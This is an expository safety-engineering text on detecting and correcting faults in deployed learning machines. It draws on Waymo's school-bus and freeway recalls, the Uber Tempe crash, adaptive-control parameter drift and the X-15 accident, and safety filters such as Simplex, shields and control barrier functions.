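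To help luggage screeners stay alert, airports use software that inserts false pictures of weapons among the X-ray images. The software also measures how many of these the screeners catch. A company could do the same with remote assistants by mixing recorded questions with known answers into their work. It cannot plant real driving faults on a public road, so safety drivers have to practise on a closed track or in a simulator.

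### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

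The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the driver got an audible warning 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's built-in emergency braking to avoid conflicts with its own system.

The driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and inadequate measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two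 people in each test car to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom checked the recordings.

Engineers had chosen the one-second wait and the assumption about crossings, so the crash is weak evidence about machines learning the wrong lessons. It is much better evidence about human supervision. Uber's safety argument depended on a person noticing a rare failure without useful warning, and the company did little to check whether that person was watching.

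### How the school-bus fault came to light

Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025, after a software update. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, which was dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

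Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. But outsiders supplied much of the evidence. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round a bus that month. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about another incident. According to NHTSA, the car in that incident stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near students who were getting off.

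School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm. By late November the school district there had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. According to Education Week (2026), both districts reported violations to the police, who fined or cited the company. The Los Angeles district said it had no documented incidents. The number of known violations depends partly on where someone has fitted cameras and reviews the pictures.

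Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in these events. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software was meant to stop cars from prioritising clearing the way over staying still for a school bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the fix, so the recall didn't change how they drove, but it put the defect and the promised remedy on public record.

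The fix reached the last car 56 days after the first known case. At NHTSA's figure of about two million miles a week for the fleet, Waymo's cars drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. The school district had asked Waymo to take the quicker step of keeping its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

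Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on self-driving safety, asks what criteria a company should use in such a case. He points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo had documented proof of illegal driving and could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Lung and Carlson report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the school district did work together on the technical side, meeting in December to review the collection of data on buses' light patterns.

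### The remote agent who answered "No"

On 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence from video evidence. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed before the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a human driver behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

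The car had stopped as the law required and requested help, but the human agent's answer led it to break the law. In its preliminary account, the NTSB does not say what pictures the agent had or why the agent gave that answer, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

A mistaken "no" to this question sends the car past children, which is far worse than the delay of perhaps a minute that a mistaken "yes" causes an empty car. If a fleet asks about 500 buses with active signals each week and its agents wrongly answer "no" 1% of the time, five cars a week will pass a loading bus. A second agent who looks at the same dark or blurred picture is likely to make the same mistake, so the car could instead wait until its own cameras show the stop arm folded away.

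NHTSA had raised the matter five weeks before this incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the car or the agent used to decide that the car could proceed. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised further concerns about self-driving companies' use of remote staff.

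### Whether the fix worked

Violations continued after November 2025. The NTSB is also investigating incidents in Austin on 14 January and, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, on 25 March. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, according to the agency's filing, "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total in the filing is not public.

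That majority shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. Installation finished eight weeks after the first known case and 18 weeks before 25 March. If violations had continued at the same weekly rate throughout those 26 weeks, about 70% of them would have come after the fix. If only 55% did, the weekly rate fell by almost half. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth without the total number of violations and their dates. Some of the later incidents may also have a different cause, as the one with the remote agent suggests.

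Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation depends on somebody recording the car and reporting it to the police. The first known violation, in September 2025, led to no citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

In January 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars deal safely with thousands of school buses a week, and that he was confident they did so better than people. He pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. By then the district had counted about two dozen by Waymo in roughly half a school year, or one for every 200 or so by human drivers at that earlier rate. The comparison favours Waymo only if its cars accounted for more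 than about one in 200 encounters with stopped buses. NHTSA's letter of December 2025 asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but a fair comparison also needs the same count for human drivers.

The public record does not show whether a learned component was at fault. In the recall report, the field for the cause is blank. The defect description mentions a changed method of predicting what other road users will do, but not whether Waymo wrote that method by hand or trained it on data. Waymo has published research on predictors that learn from recorded driving, so a learned component is plausible. But the fault could equally lie in hand-written priorities applied to a reasonable prediction. Engineers might have fixed it by changing one line of code, by retraining, or both.

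### Taking the cars off the freeway

Another way to correct a fault is to narrow the operating domain, so that the machine no longer meets the situation it handles badly. Waymo did this three times in 2026 because its cars kept driving into freeway construction zones.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records 13 cases in which Waymo cars drove past signs or cones marking a closure. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started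 returning to freeways on 25 June.

Nineteen weeks later, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. Waymo said its recent encounters with construction zones on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

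The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which cover 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One is for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy the day after filing (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The other is for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view. Waymo had finished that update on 6 November.

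Unlike a software fix, a smaller operating domain lets the company act before anyone knows the cause, and lets anyone with a map check that the cars comply. Acting early was useful in May, because Waymo was still describing the cause as one thing "and/or" another when it filed the recall in July. The construction-zone reports, like the school-bus report, do not indicate whether a learned component failed.

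However, a boundary helps only if it keeps the cars away from the hazard. Barring them from freeways protects freeway construction crews but not crews on city streets. It also moves trips onto those streets, where the cars meet more pedestrians. Barring the cars from one type of road would not keep them away from school buses, so the Austin district proposed limiting the hours when they drive. Cars kept off freeways also gather no evidence about how they drive there. Testing with staff at the wheel provides that evidence, but the staff must stay alert while watching a car that rarely makes mistakes.

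Someone must also decide when to widen the domain again. In April and June, Waymo made that decision itself, and the problem came back both times. Under the November order, Waymo's cars cannot return to California's freeways until the company convinces the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. An outside reviewer may know less about the technology than the company does, but it does not lose fare revenue while the cars are off the freeways.

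### From the first report to a confirmed correction

Correcting a fault in service takes six steps: detect it, contain it, diagnose it, retrain or rewrite, retest, and confirm the result in the field. Suppose 100 jar-packing arms work in several warehouses, and a customer complains of a cracked glass jar.

A single complaint may not indicate a fault, so the team searches its records for similar cases, including runs that the arms logged as successes. It finds that one in 500 glass jars on grey trays arrives cracked. The team could have found this sooner by weighing or photographing a sample of finished packages, because the arms' logs record only that each package closed.

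The team then contains the fault, even before it knows the cause. It might send all glass jars on grey trays to human packers and save the recordings, software versions and settings from the affected runs. If the team has already written down what will trigger such a step, it can act without first arguing about lost income. The trigger should depend on how serious the harm is. Ten cracked jars in a week might be enough to stop the machines from packing one product, but the whole fleet should stop if a machine hits a worker even once.

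The team has to find out whether the fault comes from a wrong lesson, a worn gripper, a programming error or an attack. It repeats the task with a new gripper, then with the previous version of the policy, then with the same jar on a white tray. If only the tray makes a difference, the policy has probably learned a shortcut. If the previous version handles both trays well, the team can concentrate on what the last update changed. Waymo's report links the school-bus fault to one release in this way. It also shows that the changed part may not be the only part at fault, because the feature for clearing the way was already in the cars before that release.

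Retraining suits a fault that comes from gaps in the data, such as too few glass jars on grey trays. A written rule suits a requirement that people can state exactly, for instance that a car must stay still while a stop arm is out. But the rule works only if the car recognises a stop arm in rain, low sun and darkness, and recognition usually depends on learning. The data on light patterns that Waymo and the Austin district discussed would help with recognition, whether Waymo used them for training or testing.

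The corrected version goes back through the release gate, where the team also replays the original incidents. It helps to change one thing at a time. Waymo's November release included the main fix and other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so a fall in violations alone would not show which change had worked.

Confirming a correction in the field takes longer than many teams allow. If the arms cracked one in 500 of the affected jars before the correction, the team might want to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 5,000. To show this, the arms must handle about 15,000 glass jars on grey trays without cracking any. If each arm packs 1,000 glass jars a day and 2% of them are on grey trays, a pilot with five arms handles 100 such jars a day and needs 150 days. All 100 arms would need about a week, but every arm would then be running the unconfirmed version.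 The team can shorten the pilot by putting more glass jars on grey trays; with half of them on grey trays, five arms need six days.

A car company has fewer such options on public roads. At 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses a week, a fleet needs ten weeks of term without a violation to rule out a violation rate of one in 10,000. The company must count both violations and encounters independently of the cars, for example by using the cameras on the buses to record violations, because a car that mistakes a bus for a van will log neither the bus nor the violation. If the fault returns during this period, the team restores the containment measure and goes back to the diagnosis. Otherwise, a named person closes the case, and the recordings of the fault become a permanent part of the release gate.

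## Limiting what the machine can learn

Watching a machine in service reveals a wrong lesson only after the machine has learned it, and often after it has acted on it. A team can also limit in advance what the machine can learn. Engineers have the longest experience of this in adaptive control, where the designer writes a formula and the controller adjusts only a few numbers in it, called parameters, while it runs. This is online learning on a very small scale. Some autopilots, car engines and insulin pumps use adaptive control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy, 2021) covers seven decades of the field.

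### A simple update law

Suppose a drone's controller has to learn how much thrust its motors produce. The designer assumes that thrust equals θ × command, where the command runs from 0 to 1, and the controller repeatedly updates θ:

new θ = old θ − γ × (predicted thrust − measured thrust) × command

The number γ sets the size of each step. If the true θ is 10 newtons and the controller starts at 8, it predicts 4 newtons for a command of 0.5 but measures 5. With γ = 0.4, θ rises to 8.2, and each further step removes a tenth of the remaining error. *Lessons from Adaptive Control* (Annaswamy, 2023) gives a short proof that, under a law of this kind, θ never moves further from its true value. The proof assumes exact measurements and a formula with the right structure.

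Even then, the data may not contain enough information to determine the parameters. Suppose the formula has a second parameter, so that thrust = θ₁ × command + θ₂. While the drone hovers at a command of 0.5, the controller can learn only that 0.5θ₁ + θ₂ = 5 newtons. The true values, 10 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 30 and −10. The false pair produces no error in the hover, yet at a command of 0.7 it predicts 11 newtons instead of 7. This pair is a rival rule like those a neural network can learn, but with only two parameters.

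The solution is persistent excitation, which means varying the command enough to tell the candidates apart. But these variations disturb the hover, and Annaswamy describes performance and learning as conflicting objectives. A controller can also follow its target closely with the wrong parameters, so good tracking does not prove it has learned the right ones. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, add that adaptive controllers tend to fit the latest observations too closely.

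### Parameter drift

Parameter drift is a gradual movement of the learned numbers towards bad values. The best-known demonstration comes from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They simulated a machine that the designer believes to follow a simple rule:

rate of change of output = −output + 2 × command

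The simulated machine also has a fast, strongly damped motion that this model leaves out. Real machines always have some unmodelled motion, for example because their parts flex or their motors respond with a delay. The controller sets

command = −*K* × measured output + *L* × target

and adjusts *K* and *L* to make the output behave like that of a reference model. According to the simple rule, any positive *K* is stable. With the extra motion included, a standard calculation puts the limit at about *K* = 17. The simulations began far below this, at *K* = 0.65.

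In one run, the target was zero and a constant disturbance of 3 was added to the output. The update law changes *K* in proportion to the error times the measured output. When the target is zero, the error equals the measured output, so *K* changes in proportion to the square of that output and can never decrease. A larger *K* shrinks the measured output but cannot bring it to exactly zero, so *K* keeps rising until the machine becomes unstable. Sensor noise can have the same effect because it appears in both the error and the measured output, and the square of the noise has a positive average.

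Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. Halving that disturbance makes the drift take four times as long, but even a tiny disturbance eventually makes the machine unstable if it persists. In another run, with a disturbance that rose and fell regularly, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation while *K* drifted towards the limit, so someone watching only the output would have had little warning.

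A different run became unstable even though the parameters were still within the range that would be stable if they stayed constant. The target in that run oscillated at a frequency where the machine's response lagged by half a cycle, so the feedback reinforced the oscillation instead of damping it. Keeping each parameter in a range that is safe for a fixed controller therefore does not always prevent instability.

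The paper concluded that engineers could not confidently use the adaptive algorithms of the time. That conclusion applies to algorithms without the later remedies. Annaswamy dates stability proofs for linear systems to 1980, and robustness to disturbances and unmodelled motion to the 1990s.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. It broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

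That system adjusted its gains, which set how strongly the controls responded to the aircraft's motion, to keep them high without causing large oscillations. Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence or the pilot's activity could lower the gains regardless of how much control the aircraft needed. They also found that the aircraft still handled acceptably at the minimum gain, which shows the value of a safe lower limit.

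Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the flight in a detailed simulation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. The original adaptive controller failed, while a modern one recovered the aircraft. This is evidence that the control law mattered, but a simulation of the aircraft and its controller cannot show how much the other failures contributed.

In NASA's (2015) broader account, a motor in an onboard experiment produced electrical arcs at high altitude and disturbed critical aircraft systems. The pilot received conflicting information from failing equipment, one instrument did not show which mode it was in, and ground staff did not tell him about faults they could see. The control system then went into a sustained oscillation that prevented the aircraft from recovering in pitch. Engineers had considered this oscillation harmless when they looked at the control system on its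 own.

The chain of events began with an electrical fault, so the crash is poor evidence about slow parameter drift. A team setting limits can learn from it to test the adaptive part together with failures elsewhere in the machine. NASA quotes Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, as saying that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the oscillation. The investigators also used describing functions, a classical way to calculate when a control system will oscillate.

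### Five ways to restrain the update

Let Δ be the change that the ordinary update law would make to a parameter θ. Engineers can restrain it in five ways:

| Limit | Update | What it guarantees | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping, or projection | new θ = θ + Δ, moved to the nearest value between θ_min and θ_max | θ never leaves the range | The range contains a good value and excludes dangerous ones |
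| Dead zone | Δ = 0 if the error is no larger than *e*₀ | Errors up to *e*₀ cause no learning | *e*₀ exceeds the error that noise and disturbances leave behind |
| Leakage | new θ = θ + Δ − λ(θ − θ₀) | A constant pull towards the default θ₀; bounded updates cannot push θ away forever | The default is safe and λ is strong enough |
| Rate limit | new θ = θ + Δ, with Δ cut to at most *r* in either direction | θ moves by at most *n* × *r* in *n* steps | Someone or something reacts before θ has moved too far |
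| Freezing | new θ = θ | θ stays as it is | The frozen value is good, and the machine and its surroundings do not change much |

Their effects are easy to compare on the simulated machine with the constant disturbance, where *K* started at 0.65 and became dangerous at 17. Clipping *K* at 5 would stop the drift there. A dead zone of 0.5 would stop it at *K* = 2.5, because the measured output would have fallen to 0.5 by then. But a dead zone of 0.05 would not stop it until *K* reached 29.5, well past the point of instability. A leak towards *K* = 1, with λ one tenth of γ, would balance the drift at about 2.9. A rate limit of 0.1 an hour would allow nearly a week for somebody to notice, but the machine would still become unstable if nobody did. (These figures assume that *K* moves slowly compared with the machine.)

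Each limit also has a drawback. Clipping prevents the controller from learning a correct value outside the range. A dead zone leaves small errors uncorrected, and a leak pulls even a correct value towards the default. A rate limit slows useful learning as much as harmful learning. Freezing prevents the controller from adapting to wear. It also preserves any bad values already learned, so a team should restore the last approved values before freezing a misbehaving controller.

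Clipping always keeps θ in its range, but this does not guarantee that the whole machine stays stable, which takes more assumptions to prove. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove stability for a smooth form of projection, even when the machine has motion that its model leaves out. Their proof applies to linear machines whose behaviour does not change over time and whose complete state the controller can measure. A machine with several parameters may also need a limit on their combination, because two values that are each safe alone can be dangerous together.

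Nguyen, of NASA's Ames Research Center, used the Rohrs example to study another change to the update law. The limit on the setting that controls this change depends on the kind of uncertainty, so the designer still has to know something about what the model leaves out. Filtering the signals does not easily solve this problem. Rohrs and colleagues report that filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which an input could destabilise the machine.

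### A wrong correction inside the limit

In a hypothetical example, a heating controller sets the heat from the outdoor temperature and learns a correction of up to 3 °C for each room. Every night it changes the correction by a tenth of the difference between the set temperature and the sensor reading. One room is at its set temperature of 20 °C, but its sensor has developed a fault and reads 2 °C low.

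On the first night the sensor shows 18 °C, so the controller adds heat. The correction passes 1 °C on the seventh night, reaches 1.9 °C after a month and settles at 2 °C. The room is now at 22 °C and the sensor shows 20 °C. The sensor reading matches the target, so learning stops and the correction never reaches its limit.

The limit prevents any fault from making the controller add more than 3 °C. A dead zone of 0.5 °C would reduce the overheating to 1.5 °C, and a rate limit would only delay it. Neither the limit nor the other remedies detect this fault, because the controller's only information about the room comes from the faulty sensor.

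A tighter limit would make the fault visible, but an entirely different problem can look the same:

| Situation | Limit on the correction | Correction learned | True temperature | Sensor reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor reads 2 °C low | 3 °C | 2 °C | 22 °C | 20 °C |
| Sensor reads 5 °C low | 3 °C | 3 °C | 23 °C | 18 °C |
| Sensor reads 2 °C low | 1 °C | 1 °C | 21 °C | 19 °C |
| Sensor is right, but a draught cools the room by 2 °C | 1 °C | 1 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C |

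In the last two rows, the controller has the same correction and the same reading, although one room is too warm and the other too cold. Somebody has to go there with a second thermometer to tell the two cases apart. A limit on learning can therefore prompt a human check, but a person still has to find the cause.

Modern petrol cars have used this arrangement for decades. The engine's computer calculates how much fuel to inject for the air coming in, and an oxygen sensor in the exhaust indicates whether the mixture had too much or too little fuel. The computer uses these readings to learn a percentage correction, called the long-term fuel trim. Small corrections compensate for wear and ordinary differences between engines. If the correction stays too large, the computer stores a fault code such as "system too lean" and turns on a warning light, and a mechanic looks for the cause.

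The limit on fuel trim, the correction an engine's computer learns to make to the fuel supply, differs between engines, so this example uses an invented limit of 20%. If a cracked hose lets in air that the computer does not measure, and the engine needs 25% more fuel as a result, the driver gets a warning. If the engine needs only 12% more, the computer adds the fuel and the driver gets no warning. A faulty oxygen sensor that wrongly indicates too little fuel can raise the trim by the same 12%, which gives the engine too much fuel. A mechanic who reads the stored trim during a service can investigate either fault before the trim reaches the limit.

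The heating controller could similarly alert a person when the correction passes 1 °C, which would happen on the seventh night, while still allowing corrections up to 3 °C. The team should set the limit based on the harm a wrong correction of that size could do, and the alert threshold based on the corrections that healthy rooms normally need. If half the rooms need more than 1 °C, people will soon ignore the alerts. If the largest tolerable error is smaller than the ordinary correction, no limit on learning will make the controller safe, and it needs a second sensor.

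### Why limits on a network's weights say little about its behaviour

In the drone's formula, θ has a physical meaning. If θ stays between 8 and 12, the designer can calculate the largest error in predicted thrust for any command. The individual weights of a large neural network have no such meaning, so a limit on each of them is hard to translate into newtons or metres per second.

The distance between a network's old and new weights is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Tiny changes to many weights can add up. If one unit receives 10,000 signals of size 1, and training raises each weight by 0.001, the unit's output rises by 10. Large changes can also cancel out. In a common type of network, doubling all the weights into a hidden unit, along with its built-in offset, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

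Engineers can instead limit how much each layer amplifies a change in its input. These limits multiply across layers, so if each of ten layers can at most double a change, the whole network could amplify it 1,024 times. The true figure is usually far smaller, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. A policy with low amplification can also still be wrong. For example, a gripper that closes equally hard on every object does not amplify changes in its input, but it will crush glass jars.

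If a team freezes every layer except the last, limits on weights become useful again. The output is then a sum of signals from the frozen layers, each multiplied by a weight. If there are 100 signals, each between −1 and 1, and each weight may change by up to 0.01, the output can change by no more than 1. Adaptive control assumes a similar formula, in which unknown parameters multiply known quantities. But the last layer can only recombine what the frozen layers already detect. If they do not distinguish glass from plastic, the last layer cannot learn to adjust the grip to the material.

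*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) compares the program that runs a neural network to an interpreter for a set of learned rules. A team could show that this program meets DO-178B, an aviation software standard, and still not know what the aircraft would do, because the aircraft's behaviour depends on the learned rules.

### A fixed controller with a small learned correction

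Many designs avoid the problem by limiting the network's contribution to the command instead of its weights. A conventional controller does most of the work, and the machine learns a correction to it:

command = fixed controller's command + learned correction, clipped to between −*c* and +*c*

However strange the learned correction is, the final command never differs from the fixed controller's command by more than *c*. This holds for a network of any size and requires no understanding of its weights. (A safety filter acts on the finished command instead.)

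A small correction can still do damage if it is always in the same direction. Suppose a learned component can change a robot arm's speed by up to 2 cm per second. If nothing counteracts a constant error of that size, the arm is 1.2 metres off course after a minute. If the fixed controller pulls the arm back at 0.5 cm per second for every centimetre it strays from its path, the arm settles no more than 4 cm from the path. The team then needs a margin of at least 4 cm around the path, plus an allowance for the controller's own errors.

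The safety argument depends on whether the fixed controller can cope with any correction up to *c*. Robust control, another branch of control theory, addresses this by treating the correction as an unknown disturbance of limited size. Brunke and colleagues note that its guarantees hold for disturbances within bounds set in advance, and that the method is largely limited to linear systems. For a complicated arm or vehicle, the team may have to rely partly on tests with the correction held at its worst values.

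NASA adopted a related design for its Space Launch System rocket. An adaptive part adjusts how strongly the rocket's fixed-gain controller responds, increasing the response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and reducing it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion, flying more than 100 trajectories that covered normal and extreme scenarios. NASA says the tests advanced the system's readiness for flight, but does not give a failure rate.

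Learned corrections can drift too, even when they are added to a fixed controller. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (Paredes, Bernstein and Goel, 2023) addresses this problem on a multicopter drone. The drone's fixed-gain autopilot had an added adaptive part that kept learning in flight, and sensor noise could make the learned parameters drift. The researchers placed a dead zone in front of the adaptive part and compared three versions of it. In simulation and in physical tests, the modified autopilot could keep improving on the fixed one while the dead zone prevented drift. They acknowledge that, as expected, more protection against measurement disturbances makes tracking less accurate. The experiment supports using the dead zone on one kind of drone, and a constant sensor bias larger than the dead zone could still cause the autopilot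 to learn incorrect corrections.

Alexander and colleagues suggest how to argue that such an adaptive system is safe. In normal conditions, and in abnormal conditions that a conventional controller can handle, the adaptive system should behave the same as the conventional one, apart from differences too small to affect safe flight. The team can check this by running the two side by side. The adaptive system should also be safe in some conditions where the conventional one is not, such as after wing damage. The part that compensates for damage must not increase the risk when there is no damage.

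These requirements conflict over how large the limit should be. A correction small enough to be harmless in normal flight may be too small to save an aircraft with a damaged wing. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, describe the same difficulty in jet engines. Engineers normally keep an engine well away from surge, a violent pulsation of the airflow that can destroy it. In their example, the safety margin is 6.6% in expected conditions but only 1% when the pilot needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. A learning controller that must always keep the larger margin may be unable to prevent the collision. They add that it is impractical for engineers to work out detailed limits for a controller with many inputs.

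They propose letting the system reassess the risk during flight and change the limits itself. But this adds a second automatic judgement that can be wrong, and they warn that changing the limits during operation could cause a sudden jump in the controller's output. The extra risk may sometimes be worthwhile in flight, because an aircraft with a failing engine cannot stop in mid-air. When a factory arm's learned correction reaches the limit, the arm can usually put down its load, wait and call a technician, who finds out what has changed before anyone raises the limit.

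## Limiting what the machine can do with what it has learned

Clipping a learned correction works only if a conventional controller can do most of the job. Such a controller is hard to write for a task like picking crumpled bags out of a pile, so the policy has to produce the whole command. The second form of bounded learning suits such tasks because it lets the policy learn anything and uses a safety filter to replace any command that would take the machine out of a defined safe region.

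The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works, so a team can retrain the policy and keep the same filter. But the filter needs the machine's position, a model of how the machine moves and a definition of which states are unsafe. It also covers only harms that somebody can describe as unsafe states, which leaves out cases like the knife handed gently to a toddler.

### Four designs

Suppose a warehouse cart drives towards a wall and must stay at least 0.2 m away from it. Its brakes can reduce its speed by 1 m/s every second. At 1.5 m/s it needs 1.125 m to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate), so it has to start braking at least 1.325 m from the wall.

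In the Simplex design, a decision module switches the machine between two controllers. The learned controller normally drives, but the module gives control to a simpler, trusted one if the learned controller's commands could lead to an unsafe state. If the module checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.15 m before the next check, so the module has to switch about 1.48 m from the wall. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and calls the test for when to switch the key challenge.

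The trusted controller can be much less capable than the learned one. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to be a simple, verified way to keep the machine safe or return it to safety. For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

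Engineers disagree about whether the backup controller must be verified beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. Designs also differ in what happens after the backup takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup stays in control permanently in the traditional Simplex design. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that returns control to the main controller once the machine is safe and stable.

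A shield starts from a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) writes the rule in temporal logic, a precise language for what must always or never happen over time, and uses an algorithm to build the shield from it. Suppose the cart must never enter a lift shaft unless the lift is there. The team divides the corridor into cells and describes how the cart and the lift can move from one moment to the next. If the cart rolls on for one cell after a stop command, the shield must block it from driving forward from the second-last cell before the shaft whenever the lift is away or could leave before the cart arrives.

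Reachability analysis works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the machine might be unable to avoid them. At 1.5 m/s, this includes every position less than 1.325 m from the wall. The calculation assumes the worst case for anything uncertain, so if oil on the floor could reduce the braking to 0.75 m/s², the distance grows to 1.7 m. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) let the learner act freely inside the remaining safe region and apply the computed safe action at its edge. They acknowledge that the calculation scales poorly with the number of quantities needed to describe the machine.

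The fourth design is based on a control barrier function, which measures how much safety margin the machine has left. The filter limits how fast that margin may shrink. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a small optimisation problem that a computer solves while the machine runs, to find the permitted command closest to the one the filter received. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) includes applications to car safety systems and a robot that walks across stepping stones.

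| Design | What it does about an unsafe command | What the team needs beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplex | Switches to a trusted controller | The trusted controller, and a test of whether it can still rescue the machine |
| Shield | Blocks the command or substitutes a permitted one | A formal rule, and a simplified model of the machine's states and actions |
| Reachability | Applies a computed safe action at the edge of the safe region | Equations of motion, motor limits, and a bound on disturbances |
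| Barrier function | Changes the command as little as possible | Equations of motion, a measure of the margin, and evidence that a permitted command always exists |

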